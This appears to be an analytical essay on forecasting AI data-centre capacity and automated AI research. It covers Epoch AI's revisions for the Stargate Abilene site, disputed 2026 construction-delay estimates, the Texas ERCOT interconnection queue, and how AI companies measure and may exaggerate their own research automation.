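Epoch's report of 17 April 2026 overestimated how many buildings were operating. It counted four, with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. The buildings had looked complete from above since March, but five days after the report Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which matched only two buildings. Epoch now estimates that the third and fourth began operating on 23 May, which halves its figure for mid-April. This error is larger than a factor of 1.4, although Epoch's estimate of each building's size barely changed.

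By autumn the published figure was too low. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Oracle executive told investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 megawatts. Epoch's database listed four buildings and 421 megawatts until 28 October.

Epoch publishes a log that labels each change to the database as a revision or as progress in construction. The entries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* for Abilene show why the labels need care:

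| Date in the log | Label | Change in IT power | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Revisions | 421 to 618 MW | Two more buildings, delivered by 10 September, and a slightly lower figure per building |
| 1 November | Buildout progress | 618 to 824 MW | An estimate that the last two buildings had started operating |

The first entry combines two changes. Epoch lowered its figure for each building from about 105 megawatts to 103, which alone would have cut the four-building total from 421 to 412. It also added 206 megawatts for the two buildings that Oracle had announced in September. Only the first change is a revision in the sense used for GDP. The second is real construction that Epoch recorded late, although it also changes the published figures for September and October.

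The second entry has the weaker evidence, although its label implies stronger evidence. In March, the eighth building looked roughly as the third had the previous September. Epoch estimated that the third was operating seven months after that September, so it added seven months to March to get early November for the eighth. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, and the latest high-resolution image that Epoch lists for the site is from July. Six buildings amount to about 880 megawatts, so the only evidence that Abilene has passed a gigawatt of facility power is this extrapolation.

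The result also depends on the estimate of each building's power. Epoch had six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, before it chose 147. At 190 megawatts, six buildings are enough for a gigawatt, so Abilene reached a gigawatt by 10 September. At 147 megawatts it needs seven buildings, and at 139 it needs all eight.

### What a naive growth rate would make of it

To someone who noted only the headline figure, the site would have appeared to grow from 421 megawatts on 27 October to 824 on 1 November, or by about 81 megawatts a day. If it kept doubling every five days, it would pass 2,000 megawatts of IT power about a week later.

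The figures compared should all come from the same vintage and be dated by when the buildings started operating. In the November vintage, Abilene had 206 megawatts on 24 December 2025 and 824 megawatts on 1 November 2026. That is an increase of 618 megawatts in 312 days, or about 2 megawatts a day, which is 40 times slower.

A forecaster has to open the site's record and move each gain to the date when it happened. Removing all the entries labelled "Revisions" would keep the 206 megawatts that Epoch had extrapolated and discard the 206 that Oracle had announced. Keeping the entries but using the date in the log would make all the construction since May appear to have happened within five days.

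Even the corrected dates suggest an acceleration that may not exist. Adding a pair of buildings took 150 days the first time, then 110, then 52. But Epoch inferred the first and last of these dates from how the site looked and from earlier buildings, and Oracle may have delivered the middle pair before announcing them. If the last pair actually started in January, the 52-day gap would grow to more than 110 days.

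A growth rate isn't useful for forecasting Abilene's capacity. Epoch already counts all eight of Abilene's buildings as operating, so the site's current and projected capacities are both 824 megawatts. Extrapolating beyond that would be the same mistake as extrapolating a benchmark score past its maximum.

### Milestones that resolve on an estimate

The same thing happened at New Carlisle on 19 October, when the log recorded "Buildout progress" from 910 to 1,037 megawatts. This put the site above a gigawatt of IT power, a stricter threshold than the 2025 forecast used. Epoch based the date on a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete, and added four months because other equipment was unfinished. It assumed that the roofs were done by late January, although it still described roof work in its 9 February entry. Counting from February would move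 the milestone into November.

A forecast question resolved using the database may therefore grade one forecast against another. This favours a forecaster who knows Epoch's rules of thumb over one who knows more about the site. It would be better to wait several months before resolving the question, and to require evidence dated after the site reaches one gigawatt, such as a company statement or a new image.

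Waiting also avoids counting milestones that later revisions reverse. On 1 November, Epoch raised its estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 76,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 97,000. Five days later, it cut the estimate to 53,000, mainly because it had revised its view of which chips were there. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. A question about passing 90,000 would have resolved as yes on 1 November and no on 6 November. A question about power would have been safer here, because the estimate of computing capacity depends on the type of chip as well as the power, and both are uncertain.

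### The other Stargate sites

Abilene was the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and in April 2026 it was the only one of the seven American sites with any operating capacity. Epoch put the planned total at over 9 gigawatts of facility power. Five of the other six sites were to have between 1.2 and 2.2 gigawatts each. Construction on these five started between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, yet all were projected to finish in the fourth quarter of 2028. That shared date probably reflects the target for the whole project more than the progress at each site, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as five separate pieces of evidence.

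The plans also differ in how they measure power and which milestones they date. The developer of the Shackelford County site reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power to allow for hot Texas summers and the type of cooling. For two of the sites, the first dated step is the handover of a finished building to the tenant, who must still install and start the chips.

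Plans can change after construction begins. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to use an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Whether Abilene can still reach 2 gigawatts depends on how a data centre is defined. Epoch counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. Oracle and Microsoft own different hardware, but if Crusoe operates both parts, they could count as a single site of about 2.1 gigawatts. Epoch's projection for Abilene leaves out the Microsoft buildings, so a forecast question about the site needs to state whether they count.

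## The 2026 construction pipeline and the Texas grid queue

Five sites are too few to show how often data centres open late. In February 2026 Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy projects, published an estimate for the whole industry in *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026). Wang reported that developers planned to open at least 16 gigawatts of large data centres worldwide that year but had only about 5 under construction, and thought 30 to 50% of the planned capacity could be late. By April, news outlets were reporting that half of America's new capacity would open late or not at all. In June the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that its own forecast had hardly changed.

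### What each firm counted

Sightline's database held 777 data centre projects above 50 megawatts, all announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026. Around 11 gigawatts of that capacity had no visible construction under way, although a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

Sightline's count and its forecast are hard to reconcile. If 30 to 50% of the capacity is late, 8 to 11.2 gigawatts will open on time, so at least 3 gigawatts with no visible construction in February would have to open by December. Either Sightline expected some very fast building, or it undercounted the capacity under construction. Wang also said that 2026 was on track to beat the record of 2025, when nearly 6 gigawatts opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

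*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), the SemiAnalysis reply, traces the US claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April. Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures of about 12 gigawatts planned and about 5 under construction. The global and US figures can both include the same 5 gigawatts because, as Latitude Media (2026) noted, most of the construction was in the United States.

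The figures then changed as other outlets repeated them. TechSpot (2026) applied the worldwide delay rate to the United States and put the capacity without clear progress at 16 gigawatts instead of 11. In late July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported February's numbers as current, now attributed to a firm called Currence. All these articles repeat one count, though a reader who saw them might think several sources agreed.

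SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, separately estimated that about 40% of American data center projects due in 2026 risked missing their dates by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) relays the finding, which the Financial Times first published. SynMax looks for steps such as land clearing and the first structure, and compares them with the opening date in a company's earnings guidance or in the records of SynMax's partner IIR Energy, according to its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026).

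SemiAnalysis forecasts how much capacity North America will have at the end of 2026. Over six months, its forecast changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that they and others lease. SemiAnalysis leaves out projects it considers unlikely or dates them to 2028 or later.

| Source | What it counts | Planned for 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
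| Sightline | Announced projects above 50 megawatts, worldwide | 16 GW | 30 to 50% could be late |
| Bloomberg, using Sightline | The American part | 12 GW | 5 GW under construction |
| SynMax | American projects, checked on satellite images | Not given | 40% at risk of slipping over three months |
| SemiAnalysis | North American projects it considers likely | Not given | Own forecast moved by 1 to 5% |

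These findings can all be true at once. Suppose developers announce 16 gigawatts, an analyst who ignores the unlikely projects forecasts 9 gigawatts, and 8 gigawatts open on time. Half of the announced capacity is late, but the analyst is off by only one gigawatt.

One project can distort the announced total. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a Texas campus called Cloudburst, whose developer planned 1.2 gigawatts in total but only 50 megawatts for 2026. Some public trackers listed the whole 1.2 gigawatts for that year. That error alone would add almost 10% to Bloomberg's 12 gigawatts, and nearly all of the added capacity would later look delayed.

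But a forecast that barely moves can still be wrong. SemiAnalysis may have allowed for delays correctly from the start, or it may have been slow to update. A total can also stay the same because changes at individual sites cancel out. As evidence of its accuracy, SemiAnalysis cites its prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026. In June, that prediction matched CoreWeave's guidance, but the actual figure was not yet known.

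### What the firms sell and what the companies answered

All three firms sell more detailed versions of what they publish. Sightline's customers include utilities, developers and lenders. SynMax offers investors a list of delays by company, so investors can act before the companies change their guidance. SemiAnalysis sells site-by-site forecasts to investors and technology companies. Customers can lose money on a forecast that is wrong in either direction, so the firms have no obvious reason to prefer a high or a low delay rate, though all three benefit when readers distrust the free figures.

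OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy said that construction was on schedule at the Texas sites SynMax had singled out as late. That is hard to check because the Stargate project doesn't share its timelines, according to Latitude Media, and neither do Amazon and Meta. Without the timelines, outsiders can't tell whether "on schedule" refers to the original schedule or a revised one.

The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, so Sightline could see that about a quarter of QTS's pipeline of nearly 5 gigawatts was still under construction despite commitments to open by the end of 2025. This openness makes QTS look worse than developers whose delays nobody can measure. Because those delays go uncounted, a delay rate based on detected delays is probably too low.

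### A base rate of delay

The best available base rate for delays is Sightline's figure of 26% for 2025, but sources disagree about whether it is a share of capacity or of projects. Wang wrote that 26% of the expected capacity was delayed. Latitude Media and Axios describe the figure as a share of 110 projects, as does Sightline in a statement quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026).

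The difference matters if large projects are late more often than small ones. Suppose that 29 of the 110 projects were late and that these were on average twice as large as the other 81. The late share of capacity is then

(29 × 2) / (29 × 2 + 81) = 42%.

Another 11 projects, or 10% of the total, had quietly moved their opening dates. Including them raises the share that missed their original dates from 26% to 36%. A tracker that overwrites old dates would not show these delays, so measuring delay requires earlier versions of the schedule as well as the latest one.

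Wang expected a higher rate of slippage in 2026. Developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the worst shortages of labour and equipment, and many had still struggled to finish on time. But a forecast of all the capacity that will open in 2026 also has to include capacity delayed from 2025. If 26% of planned capacity slipped in 2025 and nearly 6 gigawatts opened, developers had planned about 8 gigawatts, and about 2 were left for 2026 or later.

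### Who was closer

A full count of the capacity that opened in 2026 won't be possible until the year ends. The closest figure so far comes from the property firm CBRE, where Vincent (2026) reports that capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of the year, with construction at a record level. That figure includes capacity that already existed, so it doesn't show how much was new.

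Other evidence suggests that Sightline's 5 gigawatts under construction was too low:

- CBRE counted 5.99 gigawatts under construction in the United States alone at the end of 2025, according to Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?*. Some of that may not have been due until after 2026, though.
- Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.
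- In Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 and Abilene together added about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power between January and November 2026. That would be a third of Sightline's worldwide figure.
- In May, S&P Global (2026) published a forecast that demand from data centres in Texas would grow by 35.9% in 2026, to 13.5 gigawatts. That is an increase of about 3.6 gigawatts in one state, although some of it may come from older sites that are still filling up.

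If Microsoft's claims are accurate, 5 gigawatts also looks low. Its chief executive said it had added about a gigawatt of capacity in each of two consecutive quarters. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which is openly hostile to the industry, searched Microsoft's announced projects and found only a few hundred megawatts that seemed to be running. Microsoft didn't answer its questions. The search could easily have missed leased or unannounced sites, but it shows how little outsiders can verify about capacity at one of the largest builders.

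SemiAnalysis was therefore probably more accurate about how much was being built. Its claim that the serious projects were on schedule has weaker support. Of the five gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch forecast in November 2025, four slipped by at least four months, which makes SynMax's 40% figure look plausible. In June, SynMax reported that several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but that about 4.5 gigawatts had moved to late 2027.

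### Forecasting by stage

A forecaster can avoid arguing about a single delay rate by dividing projects into stages. The expected capacity is

expected capacity = sum of (capacity at each stage × chance of opening in time).

Suppose that a project under construction has a 90% chance of opening by the end of the year and that one only announced has a 10% chance. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates. With Sightline's figures, the expected capacity is

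5 × 0.9 + 11 × 0.1 = 5.6 gigawatts.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected capacity |
|---|---|
| 5 GW under construction at 90%, 11 GW announced at 10% | 5.6 GW |
| All projects under construction open in time | 6.1 GW |
| Announced projects have a 20% chance | 6.7 GW |
| 10 GW under construction, because the tracker missed 5 GW | 10.1 GW |
| 10 GW under construction, because 5 GW of the announced capacity had started unseen | 9.6 GW |

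Doubling the capacity under construction changes the forecast far more than any reasonable change in the delay rates. With only 5 gigawatts under construction, a forecast of 10.1 gigawatts would require announced projects with no visible construction to have a 51% chance of opening within ten months, rather than 10%.

The last row also resolves the conflict in Sightline's figures. If 10 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction, about 40% would be late, which is the middle of Sightline's range. If only 5 were under construction, as Sightline counted, 65% would be late. So Sightline's delay rate is more consistent with SemiAnalysis's view that the count is too low than with the count itself.

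A prediction interval calculated from the probabilities alone would hide this uncertainty. If every project has 100 megawatts and they succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the total is

0.1 × √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 110 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.38 gigawatts.

An 80% interval would run only from 5.1 to 6.1 gigawatts and exclude both forecasts based on the higher count. Projects also don't fail independently, because a shortage of transformers can delay many of them at once.

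A forecaster can estimate the probability that a project at each stage will open on time by taking an old version of the project list, recording each project's stage and checking which ones opened on time. The stages need careful definitions because "under construction" can mean anything from cleared land to a building that only lacks chips. A signed agreement is weak evidence of an opening date. pv magazine USA's *U.S. data center pipeline growth slows as grid constraints mount* (2026) reports that large power users had signed construction or supply agreements for 183 gigawatts. That is about 30 times the data centre capacity that opened worldwide in 2025.

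Land clearing helps predict when a data center will open, because the median project takes about 18 months from clearing to completion. IIR Energy expected 37 gigawatts of data center capacity to open in the United States in 2027, but as of 4 August 2026 builders had not started clearing land for about 20 gigawatts of it, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). Even if they had cleared all of those sites that day, fewer than half would be likely to finish by the end of 2027, less than 17 months later.

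SynMax forecast a total in the low 20s of gigawatts. If all 17 gigawatts already started open in time, reaching 22 would require 5 of the other 20, or 25%, to open too. If only 90% of the 17 open in time, that share rises to 34%. That seems high for sites where work had not begun, unless most of them started soon after August.

### Requests to connect in Texas

Before construction, a developer who wants power from the grid has to ask for a connection. In most of Texas, these requests go through the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid. Its queue of large power users grew quickly in 2026:

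| Date | Requests in the queue | Record peak demand at the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | More than 410 GW | 85.5 GW | 4.8 |
| June 2026 | 438 GW | 85.5 GW | 5.1 |
| Late July 2026 | 474 GW | 91.1 GW | 5.2 |

The April figure comes from Knuhtsen and colleagues, and the June figure from Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) gives the July figure and the new demand peak, which ERCOT recorded on 22 July. Data centres accounted for almost 90% of the requests. The queue grew by 64 gigawatts in a little over three months, an increase equal to about 70% of the state's record demand.

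Most of these data centres will probably never exist. A request works like a cheap option, a right to do something later without an obligation to do it. Developers often pursue several sites in parallel to see which one gets permits and power first. Suppose that each request has a 20% chance of producing a connection in time. One request gives the developer a 20% chance of getting at least one, but five give

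1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

Suppose a developer wants to build one data centre but files five requests to connect to the grid, planning to drop four of them. If every developer did this, the queue would be five times too large, even though each of them intends to build. Others may have no plan to build and hope to sell a site with a place in the queue.

### How ERCOT discounts the requests

ERCOT has to decide how much of this demand to plan for. Its *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) listed large users with contracts separately from those supported by an officer's letter. In 2026 ERCOT began using information from the utilities under a new process. The resulting preliminary forecast, published in a market notice (ERCOT, 2026), was for peak demand of 278,003 megawatts in 2029 and 367,790 in 2032.

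ERCOT said the forecast was "not a prediction of what will be built" and that it expected less growth than the forecast showed. Texas Scorecard reported that a new state rule lets ERCOT ask regulators for an adjustment based on "actual historical realization rates" or other independent evidence.

The market notice proposed two ways to do this. The first was to calculate what share of the data centres and similar users expected to connect by 1 March 2026 had done so, which ERCOT would then apply to later requests. The second was to count only the requests that qualified for a new group study called Batch Zero.

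The first method assumes new requests are as likely to be built as old ones. Suppose one year's queue has 100 gigawatts and 20 get built, a realization rate of 20%. The next year, speculators increase the queue to 400 gigawatts, of which 30 will get built. The true rate has fallen to 7.5%, but applying the old rate gives a forecast of 80 gigawatts. The requests used to calculate the old rate were also close to their connection dates, so they were probably more likely to be built than a typical new request.

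ERCOT's later documents use the second method, a form of forecasting by stage, which took longer. ERCOT (2026) said in its June newsletter that the adjusted figure would have to wait for the Batch Zero classifications. Meanwhile, it planned to give the national reliability regulator a placeholder that used the previous year's adjusted figures for large users. Anyone comparing Texas forecasts from 2026 therefore needs to know whether a figure is the preliminary forecast, the placeholder or the Batch Zero version.

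Results for 2026 provide an early check on the discounting. According to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026), ERCOT lowered the preliminary forecast for 2026 demand from as much as 112 gigawatts to between 90 and 98. The July record of 91.1 gigawatts falls within the adjusted range. One summer is a weak test, though, because peak demand also depends on the weather.

### Senate Bill 6 as a screen

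Texas has also tried to make speculative requests more expensive. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, covers users of 75 megawatts or more. They have to prove that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The disclosure rule can expose duplicate requests within the state, but not those in other states.

Economists call a charge like this a screening device. It works if people who are likely to build find it worth paying and others don't, so that the decision to pay reveals something about the project. Suppose that a 100-megawatt connection is worth $10 million to a developer and that a failed request is worth nothing. The $100,000 fee is worth paying if the chance of success is above

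0.1 / 10 = 1%.

That screens out almost no one and doesn't stop duplicates. If each request has a 20% chance of success, the developer who needs one site should keep filing until another request adds less than $100,000 of expected value, which with these numbers means 14 requests. The minimum fee also deters larger projects less, since it is $1,000 per megawatt for a 100-megawatt request but $100 per megawatt for a gigawatt.

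Batch Zero has a much stronger financial requirement. To take part, most large users had to provide security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for the 100-megawatt project. How well this requirement screens projects depends on how much developers recover if they withdraw. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a draft rule under which a developer who withdraws would recover only 20% of the security left after paying the utility's costs. The table ignores those costs and assumes that successful projects recover the full amount.

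| Charge for a 100-megawatt request | Cost to the developer | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $0.1 million in every case | 1% |
| Security, fully refunded | $0.4 million in every case, for a year's interest at 8% | 4% |
| Security, 20% refunded | $4 million if the request fails | 29% |

With a 20% refund, the developer in the example wouldn't file even once, although it intends to build. A large charge can therefore remove real demand from the queue along with speculative requests. It also favours rich companies, which can provide security for several sites, over small developers with one good site.

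A low refund discourages developers from joining the queue but also from leaving it. A developer whose project has failed loses $4 million by withdrawing, so it may stay in the hope that something changes. The National Law Review notes that the draft rule met considerable opposition and that regulators might raise the refund because the state wants a shorter queue.

### What happened to filings

Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that speculative filings had started to slow after Senate Bill 6. The total queue nevertheless grew by about 28 gigawatts between the April and June figures and by another 36 by late July. Speculative filings could still have slowed if serious ones increased or fewer developers withdrew. Regulators had not finished the main rule on fees, security and site control by August, so the law hadn't yet been fully tested.

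Batch Zero had a clearer effect. On 3 September, ERCOT sorted the requests into three groups, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* summarises:

| Group | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load, which keeps capacity allocated in earlier studies | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| Studied load, which may receive all, part or none of its request | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
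| Excluded, which has to wait for a later study | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

The most advanced projects are much smaller on average than the excluded ones, as one would expect if a large request costs little more than a small one. The three groups total 496.5 gigawatts from 735 projects, whereas the August queue had 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800. The two counts clearly cover different sets of requests, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake.

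SemiAnalysis had estimated in June that 311 of the 410 gigawatts in the queue were "phantom" demand, leaving 99 gigawatts. This remainder is between ERCOT's 66.4 gigawatts of base load and its combined 194.3 gigawatts of base and studied load. But exclusion doesn't prove that a project is speculative. The classifications were also conditional, because developers could dispute them and ERCOT still had to verify the evidence behind them.

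The excluded group is large enough that its success rate matters, unlike the rate for announced projects in the earlier example. If 5% of its capacity connects, that adds 15 gigawatts, or a sixth of the record peak, compared with 3 gigawatts if 1% connects. A forecaster can't tell from the queue which rate is right, and few of the projects will produce any evidence for years.

### The pause and the audit

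On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, covering ownership, public subsidies, water and power use, and effects on nearby communities. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving grid connections for finished data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Regulators let ERCOT continue sorting projects on a later schedule, but the study itself remained on hold. It had been due to start by 2 September, with results in April 2027.

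In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed in November, which led to reports that Texas had lifted its freeze. According to the National Law Review, the reports were right about the permits, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections.

By 5 November, 93% of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions about community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Answering the questions shows some willingness to cooperate, but it costs developers far less than the security. ERCOT scheduled its findings for 10 December, and the state's utility regulators planned to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following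 Abbott pause* reported that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules.

A pause on grid connections can delay projects that look nearly certain in a forecast based on construction stage. Suppose 30% of the capacity under construction is in Texas and half of it still needs ERCOT's approval. If the pause lasts until the end of the year, 15% of the capacity can't open in time, and the average chance of opening on time falls from 90% to about 77%. Sites that generate all their own power may escape the pause, so the forecaster also needs to know how each site gets its electricity.

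## Automated AI research: milestones measured by the companies that announce them

Outsiders can't watch a company's researchers at work the way they can count a data centre's coolers on satellite images. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. By September 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all published figures on automated AI research, and OpenAI had announced reaching one of its own milestones.

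### Shares of code

In October 2024, Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. It put the share at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Google counts code that AI generates and engineers then approve. Google's researchers had already reported 50% in June 2024, more than a year before the company announced that share, because they counted characters. They divided the number of characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand.

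Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that also includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the attribution has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code.

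Whether a well-known forecast came true depends on which of these measures is used. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to the newsletter The State of AI, he later told the head of Salesforce that Anthropic had reached 90%, then narrowed the claim to some of its teams. If AI's share of the company's production code was a little over 80% in May 2026, the forecast had still not come true by that measure eight months after its deadline.

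None of these shares measures speed. If engineers still write as much by hand as before, a share of 25% means that total output has grown by a factor of 1.33, since the total is

handwritten code / (1 − AI share).

The factor is 2 at 50% and 4 at 75%. But if AI only replaces typing, the share can rise from 25% to 75% with no increase in output.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% was 1.6 times everything an engineer merged per day in 2024. Either people were writing more by hand than before they had the tool, or much of the code not attributed to Claude wasn't handwritten. The second seems more likely. If Claude's true share were 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the 2024 level.

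Anthropic calls the eightfold increase almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still infers from it that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. A common economic model shows why the answer depends on the assumptions:

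research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s),

where s is the importance of coding. If other work stays constant and s is one half, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. The gain falls to 2 if s is one third, or if s is one half but the extra code is so wordy that it amounts to only four times as much.

### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has been trying to establish a common vocabulary for such work. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under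 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

This kind of index can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. If many tasks were just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved many of them across it. This also makes the index hard to extrapolate. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 51% in February 2027, while the S-shaped curve used earlier for benchmark scores, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 92%. Two observations are too few to choose between them.

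Anthropic's own models rated the work, using internal records such as Slack messages. The models may have been too lenient, but a constant error rate can't explain the rise. If they had wrongly rated 10% of the lower-level tasks at the higher level in both months, the February figure would have been about 10% or more, and it was under 1%. Leniency could explain the rise only if it increased between the two months, for example because Anthropic changed the rating model or staff began to describe their work differently. An outside reviewer could check this by having people rate a random sample of the records from both months.

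OpenAI also used Epoch's classification, but to sort the text its coding agents produced by type of research activity. It found that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of that text. This is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because an AI can lead a task that a person chose.

### The research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first deadline "according to our measurements". The description of the intern had changed since October 2025.

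| Date | Description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant, running on hundreds of thousands of chips |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern that handles tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | A system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

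The March version comes from a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. By September, "under human direction" had replaced "autonomous", and the announcement did not mention the number of chips. The final wording still fairly describes an intern, who also works on assigned tasks with supervision. But the original goal was loose enough that several quite different systems could meet it.

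Even the final definition includes no success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completes one multi-day task in ten or nine in ten. OpenAI does report that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. It also says the need for steering rises with complexity, and a task of a few days is several times longer.

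The success rates come from an AI classifier and leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Suppose 45 of 100 sessions succeed, 15 fail and 40 are unclear. The published rate would be 45/60 = 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Long research tasks probably have unclear outcomes more often than short ones, so the published rate is likely to be least reliable for the tasks that define the milestone.

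OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much its staff use agents. In mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had grown too.

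For the March 2028 target, a forecaster should separate the announcement from the achievement. Suppose there is a 40% chance that OpenAI will have a system that an outside panel would accept as an automated researcher. If it does, OpenAI will say so with a probability of 95%. If it doesn't, it may still declare success on its own definition, say with a probability of 50%. The chance of an announcement is then

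0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68%,

and after an announcement the chance that the panel would agree is 0.38/0.68, or 56%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but a forecast question that resolves on OpenAI's statement is clearly a different question from one that resolves on an outside test.

Safety pauses could delay the target, though perhaps by less time than the pauses last. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

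### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

Economic forecasters are sometimes rewarded for something other than accuracy. AI companies have stronger incentives, both to overstate their progress and to understate it. Fast progress attracts investors, staff and customers. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever when METR's assessment of its research came out in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

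But a company that reports a large acceleration may cross a threshold in its own safety policy and have to adopt stricter safeguards. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Reporting a large acceleration may also attract regulation or show rivals what works.

Companies sometimes report rapid progress for reasons other than marketing. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its figures on the same weekend that its chief scientist warned of growing dangers and called for the industry to slow down. Someone who wants mandatory safety rules also has a reason to emphasise how fast AI is advancing.

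### How much a biased source can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased expert can often convey some information to a listener who has no way to check it, but only in broad categories.

Suppose that AI has multiplied a company's pace of progress by some factor between 1 and 3, and that readers consider every value in that range equally likely. The company knows the factor and would like readers to believe a value 0.2 higher. If readers took exact figures at face value, the company would add 0.2 to the true factor. Once readers learned to subtract 0.2, the company would add more, and readers could no longer infer the factor from an exact figure.

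The company can still credibly make two vague statements. It says "modest" if the factor is below 1.6 and "large" if it is above. Readers who hear "modest" estimate 1.3, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "large" estimate 2.3. When the factor is exactly 1.6, the company would like readers to believe 1.8, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 1.6 it does better with "modest", and above 1.6 with "large". It therefore has no reason to lie, even though it is biased and nobody can check the factor.

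With more bias, fewer categories survive. If b is the bias as a fraction of the whole range, the largest possible number of categories is the largest N for which

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1.

| Preferred exaggeration | b | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 |
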